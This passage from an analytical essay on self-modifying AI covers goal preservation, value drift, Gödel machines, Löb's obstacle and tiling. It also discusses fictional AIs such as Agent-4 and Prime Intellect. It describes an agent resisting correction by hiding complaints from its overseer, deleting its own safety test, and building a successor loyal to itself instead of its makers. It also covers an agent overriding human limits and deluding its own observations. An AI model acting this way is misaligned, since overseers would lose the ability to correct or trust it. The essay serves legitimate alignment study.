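where V(π) is the value, by the present goal, of letting policy π make every later choice. The formulas differ only in the policy that appears inside V. Since the action aₜ includes the choice of πₜ₊₁, a bad successor lowers the value of the action for the realistic agent and makes no difference to the ignorant one.

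The table uses the numbers from the previous section to show how each agent would value the chess agent's edit. It also lists the main risk that Everitt and colleagues see in each design.

| Agent | Goal it scores by | Policy it expects to follow | Value of editing | Value of not editing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future goal | Either | 10 | 6 | Cares only about surviving |
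| Ignorant | Present goal | Present policy | 6 | 6 | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Present goal | Future policy | 2 | 6 | Resists modification |

After the hedonistic agent edits its goal, every outcome scores 1, so in the worst case it only tries to stay switched on and to stop anyone from restoring the old goal. Everitt and colleagues say it might instead not care whether someone shuts it down, and they don't settle when to expect each behavior.

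### What Theorem 16 proves

The formal version of goal preservation is Theorem 16 in the same paper. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, then every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original goal. In symbols,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

at every time t, whatever the environment does. The subscript on Q₁ means that the original utility function does the scoring.

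The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the current policy still acts optimally by the original goal, and it considers handing over to a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so the worse action makes handing over worth less than keeping the original policy. An optimal policy chooses the option worth more, so the next policy is also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the one after it. A realistic chess agent therefore keeps its goal, but it can still make edits that don't make it lose games, such as one that speeds up its search.

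In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved that an agent will not edit its utility function if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. He thought the condition reasonable, since there is little point in an edit that gains nothing. But the condition hides the danger that an ignorant agent, which sees every edit to itself as a tie, could make a harmful one. Everitt and colleagues later removed the condition and showed that a realistic agent can break ties in any way and still make only harmless changes.

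Hibbard also addressed a puzzle that the argument creates. If an agent judges every change by its present standards, it seemingly should refuse better predictions as well as new goals, because its present predictions look right to it. He answered that an agent can test a prediction method against past data. The scheduler can run a new traffic forecast on last month's records and see whether it does better, but it can't use those records in the same way to learn whether distance should no longer count.

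Theorem 16 gives limited reassurance. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original goal, since the agent is defined as maximising that goal. The theorem extends this result to the agent's successors. It covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy might behave badly after an action that the agent would never have taken. For example, the theorem would not guarantee good behaviour after a technician had taken over the controls for an hour and then handed them back.

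A preserved goal can also be about the wrong thing, as HQU's is. Hibbard proposed that an agent should compute its utility from its learned model of the world instead of directly from what it observes. In one of his examples, the agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the position of a switch that it can observe. It can predict the switch on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, which gives an average of 0.875. It could feed itself invented observations, but then it would lose track of the real switch and its average would fall to 0.5, so it doesn't. Hibbard showed this for two small examples and did not prove it in general. His proposal also requires the makers to describe the right thing in the world, and the agent's learned model may contain nothing that matches their description.

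### Editing by accident

Under Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to every edit that leaves its outward action unchanged, and to making no edit. The chess agent in the table scores both options at 6, so it has no reason to seek out the edit or to avoid making it by accident.

Suppose the scheduler runs short of disk space and deletes the largest file it finds, which is the part of its own code that handles cancellations. It correctly predicted that the deletion would free up space, but it also predicted that tomorrow's deliveries would run as usual, because its model of the world doesn't connect its decisions with any file on the disk. According to Everitt and colleagues, this ignorance is typical of agents whose designers treat them as separate from the world they act on.

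Telling such an agent the facts may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still rank its options by the ignorant formula. It would know that the file was part of itself, but would compare plans as if its present policy were going to carry them out. The calculation that ranks its options therefore has to account for how editing itself would change its later actions.

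An agent can also fall between the ignorant one and the realistic one, knowing that edits change its behaviour but misjudging what a particular edit will do. Suppose the scheduler copies a routing module from a rival firm with an excellent record for punctuality. The module gets its results partly by skipping drivers' breaks, which the scheduler didn't foresee because it didn't understand that section of the code. Theorem 16 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the agent knows what each edit does to it.

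### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent is almost perfectly rational. They kept the model behind Theorem 16 and added four kinds of imperfection. The agent might choose actions slightly worse than the best one, have a slightly wrong goal, hold slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too steeply. For each kind, they worked out how much future value the agent could lose in the worst case.

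Self-editing turned out to be dangerous when the agent chooses imperfectly. Such an agent picks a plan, including which successors to install, that is worth at most ε less than the best plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole future is worth at most 10, so an ε of 0.1 means the agent loses at most 1% of that maximum.

A loss in the distant future counts for very little today. If the agent's successors lose an amount δ from step t onwards, the plan's present value falls by only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent tolerates this as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). In the example, the largest loss it tolerates is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.29 at step 11 and about 1 at step 23. By step 45 it reaches the maximum of 10.

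So an agent that is within 1% of perfect today could plan to hand over to a successor that achieves nothing from step 45 onwards, because the loss, as valued today, is less than 0.1. An agent with the same tolerance but no write access would still be within 0.1 of the best available plan at step 45, because the limit on its errors would apply again at every step. The decline also depends heavily on discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same ε, the possible loss takes nearly 700 steps to reach its maximum. Setting ε to zero removes the loss and recovers Theorem 16.

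If the agent's makers really cared less about later years, nothing would have gone wrong by their standards either. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge this but think designers are more likely to use discounting for convenience, for instance because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. Those designers would still care about what happens at step 45.

The other kinds of imperfection cause losses that do not grow as the agent edits itself. Suppose the agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step. The most it can lose is 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9. For an agent whose probabilities are wrong by at most ε, the limit is

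2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or about 1.65 with the same numbers. These agents choose perfectly by standards that are nearly right, so they won't install a successor that looks worse by those standards.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large, even if the agent never edits itself. Suppose the impatient agent's makers want it to use a discount factor of 0.99, but it uses 0.9. It must choose between seven steps of full reward followed by nothing, and seven steps of nothing followed by full reward forever. At 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. At 0.99, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2, so by its makers' standard the agent has given up most of the value it could have had.

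The limit on the loss from a wrong goal also depends on the goal being nearly right in every situation. A utility function that leaves out drivers' breaks might be nearly right on a quiet Tuesday and badly wrong in the week before Christmas. ε is then the size of the Christmas error, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

In this model, the agent's beliefs are only about what the environment will send back to it. A mistake about what an edit does to the agent therefore seems to count as an imperfect choice, which is the kind of error whose harm can grow. The scheduler's mistake about its rival's module would be an example. An agent built on a neural network would probably make many such mistakes if it edited its weights by hand.

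Tětek and colleagues analyze the worst case, in which an agent uses all of its permitted error in the most harmful way, and do not claim that a typical agent would decline this badly. The decline could be milder in a model where large errors are rare or fall in random directions. The limit for imperfect choice, however, holds only on average. An agent with an ε of 0.1 could perform perfectly in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 9 of its 10 points in the other, because its average loss would be only 0.09 points.

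Tětek and colleagues doubt that being aware of its own limits would necessarily make an agent more cautious, because it would think about those limits with the same imperfect reasoning. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more precisely about its own errors would be more reluctant to edit itself.

A cruder calculation shows how small losses compound. If each edit kept 99% of an agent's remaining commitment to its goal, then after a hundred edits the agent would have 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original commitment. This is only an illustration of value drift, not the model that Tětek and colleagues used. It assumes that every error goes in the same direction and that nobody corrects them.

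### Gandhi takes the pill in small doses

An agent's goals can also slip without any error. Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* returns to Gandhi, who has just refused a million dollars to become a murderer. Someone now offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. The same person then offers him another pill on the same terms.

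The original Gandhi might decide to stop at five pills, because 95% is the lowest level at which he can trust himself to stay a pacifist. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he is already at 95%, so he cares slightly less about pacifism and doesn't mind falling to 90%. If every version accepts another 5% drop, Gandhi ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi, even though each choice was acceptable to the version that made it.

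The slide happens because the original Gandhi considers the first five pills but not what he will do once they have changed him. A realistic agent would avoid this mistake because it takes into account that its future policy will make the later choices. It would see that the first pill leads to the whole series, and would refuse it unless it could stop its later versions from continuing. An agent that looks only a few edits ahead could still slide, even if it judged each of those edits correctly.

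*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* proposes that Gandhi commit in advance to stopping at five pills. He could give a friend his most treasured possessions, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit of five is fairly arbitrary, but it can hold because he has singled it out and attached a penalty to crossing it. This lets him keep five million dollars and 95% of his pacifism.

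The later Gandhi must be unable to renegotiate with the friend, because he would want to set a new limit at 90%. He must also still care about his possessions, so the pills can't change that. An oath in a file the scheduler can edit would not bind it for long, so an equivalent safeguard would be to store its original utility function on a machine it can't write to, and have that machine shut the scheduler down if its decisions stray too far from that function.

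### Several goals in one robot

Unlike Gandhi, who has one set of values at a time, the robot in Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016) has several minds in one body. According to a description of the book reproduced in shurain's *Review of 'Crystal Society' on 'Goodreads'*, the protagonist is an AI whose goal is to understand all humans and win their adoration. She and her many siblings help control the robot, Socrates, which uses a crystal computer that seems too advanced for humans to have made.

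In this arrangement, the goal-preservation argument gives each sibling a reason to protect their own goal but not the other's. Suppose that one sibling wants adoration and another wants only to learn facts, that each controls the robot for half the day, and that either could rewrite the code that divides up the time. The sibling who wants adoration could reason flawlessly and still give herself 90% of the day. People who knew the robot would find that it had stopped visiting the library and started trying to charm everyone, even though neither sibling's goal had changed.

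Omohundro noted similarly that when an agent is made of many components, conflict between parts that are each rational often makes the whole irrational. The siblings could agree that any change to the timetable needs everyone's consent. This would stop the takeover, but it would also let any one of them veto an edit that helped all the others. They could instead merge into a single agent whose utility function gives weight to both goals. That agent would have the usual reason to preserve its utility function, including the weights the siblings settled on when they merged.

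### Resistance to correction

An agent that succeeds in preserving its goal will preserve a mistaken goal just as well. Suppose the scheduler's makers forgot to give any weight to drivers' breaks, and the depot manager now wants to add them. Judged by its present goal, the scheduler expects a future worth 6 if the goal stays the same, but only 5 if the manager changes it, because it would then deliver fewer parcels on time. It therefore has a reason to prevent the correction by any means that lowers the value of its future by less than 1, such as hiding the drivers' complaints from the manager. The same calculation leads the chess agent to refuse a useless goal.

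Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of realistic agents. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets its makers correct it, and a realistic agent with a wrongly specified goal is not corrigible. The same problem affects agents that are supposed to learn their goals over time. If the scheduler starts with a rough guess about what drivers want and judges future outcomes by that guess, it will prefer to stop learning, because a later guess would lead it to pursue something else. It might avoid this if its goal were to give drivers whatever they turn out to want, because learning more would then serve that goal.

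An agent may also remove habits that help only if its beliefs about the world are wrong. Designers often make agents explore, which means occasionally trying an option that looks worse to learn about it. A scheduler that is sure roadworks are still slowing the ring road expects to lose time by testing it. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may edit out its own exploration for this reason. The scheduler would then never discover that the roadworks had finished.

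Their theorem does not itself prove that an agent will fight its makers, since the model includes only edits that the agent makes to itself. But resistance follows fairly directly for the agent they define, provided that it has some means of resisting. A scheduler that can't see the complaints or reach the manager's computer can do very little. Omohundro doubted that barriers would hold back a sufficiently capable agent. In a short talk, he suggested that such an agent, if it couldn't change its own code, might build another agent to do the forbidden computation or run a new layer of software on top of the code it can't touch.

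Tětek and colleagues left human correction out of their model too, and they regard their results as a further reason to study it. An agent whose choices are slightly imperfect may need people to correct its goal from time to time, while an agent that plans well has more reason to stop them. A single agent could have both problems. The scheduler might plan well enough to keep the manager from changing its goal this week, but still lose that goal through its own mistakes over the next hundred edits.

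## How an agent could check an edit before running it

An agent that wants to keep its values still has to work out what each edit will do to them. For example, the delivery scheduler could have tested its rival's routing module, which skipped drivers' breaks, on last month's orders before adopting it.

A test can't rule out failures in cases it doesn't include. If the module goes wrong on a fraction p of days, the chance of n clean test days is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 300 clean days, the scheduler can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%, which might be good enough for one edit. But if it plans a thousand edits and wants their risks to add up to no more than 1%, each edit's risk must be below 1 in 100,000. The same confidence then requires about 300,000 clean days per edit, or more than eight hundred years of records. Those records would also have to resemble future days.

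A test can also measure the wrong thing, so a successor can pass it and still be worse at making the next edit. Some coding agents already edit their own code and keep the versions that do best on a set of programming problems. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score on such problems and its potential for further self-improvement.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

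A mathematical proof could cover every case at once. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite poor, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements. It also has a list of axioms, the statements it takes as given. These describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what resources computation uses, how the environment might respond, what counts as reward, and the machine's own starting software. The software can include a description of itself without circularity because a program can contain a routine that prints its own text.

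The machine's utility u is usually the total reward it expects between now and the end of its life. The proof searcher writes a candidate replacement program and tries to derive from the axioms that

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

If the proof searcher finds a proof, it checks that time t has not passed, waits until t, and hands control to the new program. The new program may overwrite anything in the software, including the proof searcher. The software stays as it is until the searcher finds such a proof.

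The option of not switching includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. Suppose the scheduler has 100 days left, and one edit would let it deliver ten more parcels a day but delete the proof searcher to free up memory. That edit is worth 1,000 parcels. If the scheduler kept searching, it would find an edit a week later that is worth twelve more parcels a day for the remaining 93 days, or 1,116 parcels. The inequality is false for the first edit, so the searcher can't prove it from sound axioms, and the scheduler keeps searching.

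Schmidhuber calls such self-changes "globally optimal" for this reason. They are optimal relative to the axioms and the original search method, and his theorem assumes the axioms are consistent.

The machine can even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one, so the goal-preservation argument is part of the design. It can also permanently delete its proof searcher if searching for proofs is a waste of time. Schmidhuber's example is a world where the most rewarding policy is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible.

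### Why the proofs are hard to find

Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the running time in proportion to its probability. With K possible instructions, a program of l instructions has probability K⁻ˡ. If a program with probability P needs f steps to produce the proof, the search can take about f/P steps. For a program of 20 instructions drawn from a set of 16, P is 1 in 16²⁰, or roughly 1 in 10²⁴. If that program needs 1,000 steps, the search could take about 38 billion years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

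The search method is still optimal in one technical sense, because the usual measure of an algorithm's efficiency ignores constant factors, and 1/P stays the same however hard the problem gets. Schmidhuber acknowledges this and expects the machine to reduce the constant by rewriting its searcher, but the original, slow searcher has to find the first such rewrite.

Some proofs would be much easier. The machine only needs to show which option will bring more reward, not how much each will bring. Schmidhuber suggests it might easily prove that doubling the speed of one routine in the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to make the change. That edit affects only the computer, where the axioms describe everything that matters. The scheduler's faster inner loop also worked as intended, but to prove that the change would get more parcels delivered, the scheduler would need axioms about how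 people drive when their instructions keep changing.

Schmidhuber answers the objection that the real world is uncertain by adding axioms about probability, so that the proofs concern expected reward. This makes proofs possible under uncertainty, but someone still has to write down the right probabilities. If the axioms leave out drivers' breaks, the agent can approve the module that skips them on the basis of a valid proof. For an agent built on a neural network, the proof would also have to account for the effects of changing weights whose function nobody knows.

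Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must also ignore some edits that would help. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because, where no proof of an edit's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, since engineers constantly try out and adopt changes they can't prove to be improvements, and most software got better that way. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber wrote that no practical Gödel machine existed yet and that building one would probably require carefully choosing the axioms and proof searcher.

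### Löb's theorem

A proof about a successor has to cover the edits the successor will make. A successor built on the same plan will make an edit whenever it finds a proof of its own, so the original needs some assurance that whatever its successor proves is true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an agent "tiles" when it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which does the same in turn, forming a repeating pattern.

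Suppose the scheduler takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Write □φ for "these axioms prove φ". If S is the statement that some future action is safe, the scheduler knows that its successor will act only if □S. To approve the successor, it needs to get from □S to S, which means proving

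□S → S.

This looks harmless, since it amounts to the scheduler accepting its own standard of proof. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system of this kind can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. In symbols,

if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ,

where ⊢ means that the system proves what follows.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and means "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose ψ is provable. Then the system can prove that if ψ is provable, φ holds. It can also prove that ψ is provable, because it can check any proof it has. It can therefore prove φ. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives ⊢ □ψ → □φ. If it also proves □φ → φ, it gets ⊢ □ψ → φ, which is what ψ means. It has therefore proved ψ, so it can also prove □ψ, and φ follows.

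An agent that trusted its own proofs about everything would therefore be able to prove anything. For example, by Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove "if I prove that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" can also prove that 1 = 2. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point using Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

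The scheduler can still approve its successor if it proves S directly for each action the successor might take. But then it has to do all of the successor's thinking in advance, and the better planner was meant to find plans that the old one couldn't.

The obstacle from Löb's theorem arises because the agent must prove its successor's safety within a proof system that the successor shares. The theorem doesn't show that the successor would do anything unsafe. The successor's axioms could be sound, and a mathematician comparing the two programs might see no reason to prefer either.

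### Ways round the obstacle

One way around this problem is to give the successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent using T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉, which can trust one that uses T₉₈. Each upgrade that improved the agent's planning would therefore also make it less able to reason about upgrades. After a hundred generations, the agent has only T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way.

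Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discussed a trick that makes the countdown indefinite. The axioms contain a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. The agent proves that its plan is safe for κ steps, and the successor only has to be safe for κ − 1. Each agent sees its successor as slightly weaker, yet every agent can run on the same text, because "κ" means the same number in each copy. This avoids the contradiction, but it looks more like a technical device than an explanation of why an agent should trust its successor.

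Making an agent more trusting can cause a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the scheduler must order new tyres but can do it on any day. It reasons that if it puts off the job today, tomorrow's version will either order the tyres or prove that a later version will. It trusts such proofs, so it concludes that the tyres will get ordered and puts off the job. Each later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever orders the tyres. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) cites work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in which agents that reason by formal proof run into either this paradox or the Löbian obstacle.

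Another approach is to use probabilities instead of requiring certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues designed a reasoner that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it as it thinks for longer. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. For example, about one in ten digits of π is a 7. If the reasoner kept pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a program could sell it one share per digit and make an average of 20 cents on each. Its prices must therefore approach 10 cents in the long run, at least for digits that no fast program can predict.

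A logical inductor doesn't expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this property alone is too weak to count as trust in its future self. A reasoner might give a statement a probability of 50% and expect its future self to work out the answer and then believe the opposite. It would expect its future probability to be 0% if the statement is true and 100% if it is false. These average to 50%, so the property holds even though the reasoner expects its future belief to be wrong.

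They therefore prove a stronger result, which *Logical Induction* (2016), the same group's longer paper, puts in plain terms. If a logical inductor is asked how likely a statement is, given that it will later consider the statement more than 95% likely, its answer will in the long run be at least 95%. This holds even for a statement that it currently considers improbable.

The result needs one restriction, because a sentence can refer to the reasoner's own future beliefs. An example is "tomorrow you will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the reasoner learned that tomorrow's probability would be exactly 50%, it would know today that the sentence was false and would be right to disagree with its future self. The theorem avoids this by letting the reasoner know its future probabilities only approximately.

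This is close to the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs, but it does not yet give the scheduler a test to run on an edit. The trusted future self is the same algorithm after more computation, not a rewritten one. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and makes no decisions, and that its good properties emerge only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. These properties therefore do not guarantee that an agent's beliefs will be reliable when it chooses a particular edit.

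In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski reported a limited tiling result for an agent that makes decisions using logical induction. Asked about the Löbian approach, he said he had lost interest in it. He thought that results about probability could be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and that it was better to prove safety properties of the whole system than to prove every action safe. He knew of nobody else still working on tiling and thought the results were far from giving useful advice about real systems.

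Demski continued the work with others, including Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, his co-authors on the paper *Understanding Trust* (*understanding trust project update*, 2026). Their tiling theorem assumes, roughly, that an agent knows which action its later self will find best. A research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens if the agent can be wrong about this by an amount ε. An edit that breaks the pattern might then look better than making no edit, but by no more than ε. This gap closes only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. The note doesn't show that it will shrink, and an agent that edits itself keeps changing the thing it is trying to learn about.

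### Editing the checker

All these methods require that the edit not change the checker. Suppose the scheduler accepts an edit only if it passes a set of forty tests, but it can also change the test files. One test simulates every driver's day, including breaks, and takes six hours. The scheduler proposes to delete it. The other 39 tests pass, the nightly check now finishes in ten minutes, and later versions won't detect that a new module has cut the drivers' breaks. This can happen without the scheduler intending to cut breaks, if it treats the slow test like any other slow code.

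Rerunning the old tests would catch the problem if someone had kept a copy of them. Perrier notes that, for ordinary software, people keep such records outside the program, in stored versions and release procedures. Perrier asks what happens to a system that can change everything people would use to recognise it as the same system.

The paper describes such a system with three operations on its state. U updates the system, D applies its tests, and R produces its description of itself. The order of two operations may matter, and the commutator [U, D] = UD − DU measures by how much. It is zero when testing and then updating gives the same result as updating and then testing. If R is built out of D, then [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. With R = D², for example,

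[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D].

An update that affects an agent's tests generally also affects any self-description that relies on them. Suppose a delivery scheduler describes itself as on time for 95% of parcels, where "on time" means within ten minutes. An update changes the limit to thirty minutes, and the new version reports 99%. Both figures are correct, but comparing them won't show whether deliveries improved.

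Perrier allows for cases in which the terms cancel out. For example, suppose an update swaps two states, and the test D gives one of them +1 and the other −1. The update changes D but not D², which gives +1 to both states. D² survives as a self-description because it doesn't record which state the system is in, so it would be useless for checking.

Perrier concludes that a system which can edit its own tests generally has no fixed standard of identity. The standard has to come from something that the update leaves unchanged, which Perrier calls a "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. If the system can't change the supplement, its self-modification is not fully self-directed, but if it can, nothing guarantees that the supplement will stay the same. A Gödel machine takes the first option by keeping its standard of proof fixed, although Schmidhuber's design lets the machine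 rewrite even that once it has a proof that doing so is beneficial.

This conclusion goes further than the mathematics supports. A non-zero commutator means that the order of testing and updating matters, but the order would also matter for a harmless correction to a faulty test. The commutator doesn't measure how far the system's values have moved, or in what direction. The distinction between systems that can edit their tests and systems that can't is also hard to apply. Perrier lists the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that uses testing instead of proof, among the systems with a fixed set of tests, but later gives it as an example of a system that can edit its tests.

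At least one check has to be something the agent can't edit, like the stored copy of the scheduler's original utility function. A reader of Demski's proposal similarly suggested that researchers might make more progress by assuming the learning algorithm has a fixed upper level that the AI never edits. One reply was that if nobody understands the algorithm, nobody can be sure it doesn't contain smaller agents with their own views about self-improvement. A fixed check also can't improve, so if the forty tests leave out something important, the scheduler still won't test for it, however capable it becomes.

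### Agent-4 and Sable

In two stories from 2025, an AI that its makers failed to align faces the same problem with its own successor. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through a series of AI systems. OpenBrain relies on one of them, Agent-4, to design the next, Agent-5. The company wants Agent-5 to follow its written rules, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead.

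Agent-4 can't copy its goals to Agent-5 because they are conflicting tendencies that it hasn't sorted out. Instead, it gives Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 and postpones working out the rest. This is a clever way to avoid writing down a utility function. Agent-4 also doesn't have to prove that each of Agent-5's plans serves its values, since it expects to be around to say what they are. But the plan depends on Agent-5 acquiring this goal and keeping it once it is more capable than Agent-4. The plan works in the ending where it goes ahead, so the story assumes that Agent-4 can give its successor a lasting goal, even though OpenBrain failed to do so with Agent-4.

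Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more cautious. It could try to make itself far more intelligent, but it isn't confident that the smarter version would want the same things. It therefore puts off the attempt and pursues its aims at roughly its present level until it understands the problem better. Under the theory, we would expect this of an agent that cares about its goals and knows it can't yet check the edit. The delay also slows the explosive growth that Yudkowsky predicted in his debate with Hanson, at least for a while.

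How long an agent should wait before running an edit depends on what it loses by waiting. Suppose Sable has a 60% chance of achieving its aims as it is, and a smarter version with the same aims would have a 90% chance. If a version with different aims would achieve nothing Sable wants, the upgrade is worth making once the chance of keeping its aims exceeds 0.6/0.9, or about 67%. If a rival AI is close to completion and Sable's chance without the upgrade falls to 20%, that threshold drops to about 22%, so Sable would run some edits that it thought would probably change its aims.

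## Edits to prediction

Better prediction can change what an agent does even if its utility function stays the same, because its actions depend on both its goal and its predictions. A goal that worked well with crude predictions may not work with accurate ones. Even so, better prediction looks like the safest improvement an agent could make to itself, because the agent can test a new forecaster on past records, and the goal-preservation argument gives the agent no reason to reject an edit that leaves its utility function unchanged.

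### A rule that demands more as the machine sees more

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Roger Williams imagines a programmer, Lawrence, who builds talking computers that follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people, and the Third requires it to protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with an earlier law. A chip company gives Lawrence ten million processors that communicate faster than light, and he uses them to build Prime Intellect.

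At first, Prime Intellect has to do very little to obey the First Law. During a television appearance, a man with a rifle shoots the monitor showing Prime Intellect's face, and the machine afterwards refuses to appear on stage with Lawrence, even when he orders it to. Lawrence is annoyed but proud, because the machine has put his safety above his orders, as the laws require.

Prime Intellect then works out how to use its chips to move matter at a distance. It scans a nearby hospital, where a 106-year-old woman, Caroline Hubert, is dying of a morphine overdose. It knows almost nothing about human bodies, so it scans a nurse for comparison and starts removing the differences between them. It restarts Caroline's heart, takes the morphine out of her body and deletes her tumours. It doesn't yet know that removing the morphine brings back her pain.

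Prime Intellect can't study medicine while it is keeping her alive, so it enlarges itself. It copies the working part of its processors many times over into some leftover silicon crystals, spends five minutes on operational checks and expands into the new hardware. One block a metre long is nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. Williams describes the block as an extension of Prime Intellect, with a design Lawrence would probably have used himself if he'd had the parts. The Three Laws don't change. The machine also writes its own table of associations, which holds its memories and much of its code, but it does this all the time as part of ordinary learning.

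With the extra capacity, the machine reads a medical encyclopaedia and discovers that Caroline is simply old, and that the same thing will happen to everyone on Earth unless somebody stops it. It can now foresee the harm of ageing, so the First Law requires it to intervene. By the end of the chapter it has also, without asking anyone, disabled every nuclear weapon by replacing all the radioactive material on the planet. Williams writes in his summary for the book's jacket that Lawrence "had not realized how much harm his super-intelligent creation could perceive".

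This part of the story doesn't depend on the impossible chips. The First Law applies to harms that a machine can both foresee and prevent. If a machine foresees 1% of all harms and can prevent 1% of those, the law requires it to act on 1 harm in 10,000. If both figures rise to 90%, the law, with its wording unchanged, requires the machine to act on 81% of all harms, or 8,100 times as many.

A change to the scheduler's forecasts alone could cause the same problem. Suppose its makers forbid it to send a driver anywhere it expects harm. Its old forecaster warned only of ice, so the rule stopped deliveries on a few days each winter. A better forecaster estimates that each van has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury on any working day. With forty vans and 250 working days, that comes to one expected injury a year. The rule sets no minimum risk, so it now stops every delivery.

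Lawrence tries to add limits once he sees what the machine can do. Prime Intellect accepts a rule against altering people without their permission and another against reading their minds to predict what they will do. It rejects a third, against using technology to manipulate anyone's surroundings without permission, because the rule conflicts with something the First Law already requires. Lawrence realises that Prime Intellect has found the hospital. The accepted rules evidently don't stop it from treating Caroline without her consent, presumably because it considers letting her die worse.

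Prime Intellect judges a proposed edit by its present goal, as a realistic agent would. Timing matters too. Lawrence might have been able to add the third limit an hour earlier, when Prime Intellect knew of nobody the limit would force it to abandon. A designer who waits to see what a rule requires in practice may find that the rule already leads the AI to resist changing it.

In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay written after his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Williams called the machine "under-engineered" because the Three Laws don't separate short-term goals from "supergoals", the lasting goals that define a system's purpose and ethics. He also thought Lawrence's real failure was building a machine that prevented him from fixing it. The second criticism seems stronger, because even with a supergoal of protecting human welfare, a machine that saw more problems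 would have to do more, unless the goal limited how far it could interfere. In the novel, the fix comes late, and undoing the machine's changes also erases about ten thousand years of civilisation.

### The delusion box

Prime Intellect predicts better because it learns more about the world. An agent whose goal is accurate prediction can also make its observations easier to predict. If the courier firm scores the scheduler on its forecasting errors, the scheduler could send every van down the same empty streets at five in the morning, or replace the live traffic feed with a recording.

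Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied the second kind of shortcut. Their delusion box sits between the agent and the world and runs any program the agent gives it. If the world sends an observation oᵉ, the agent sees

o = d(oᵉ),

where the agent chooses the function d. At first d passes everything through unchanged.

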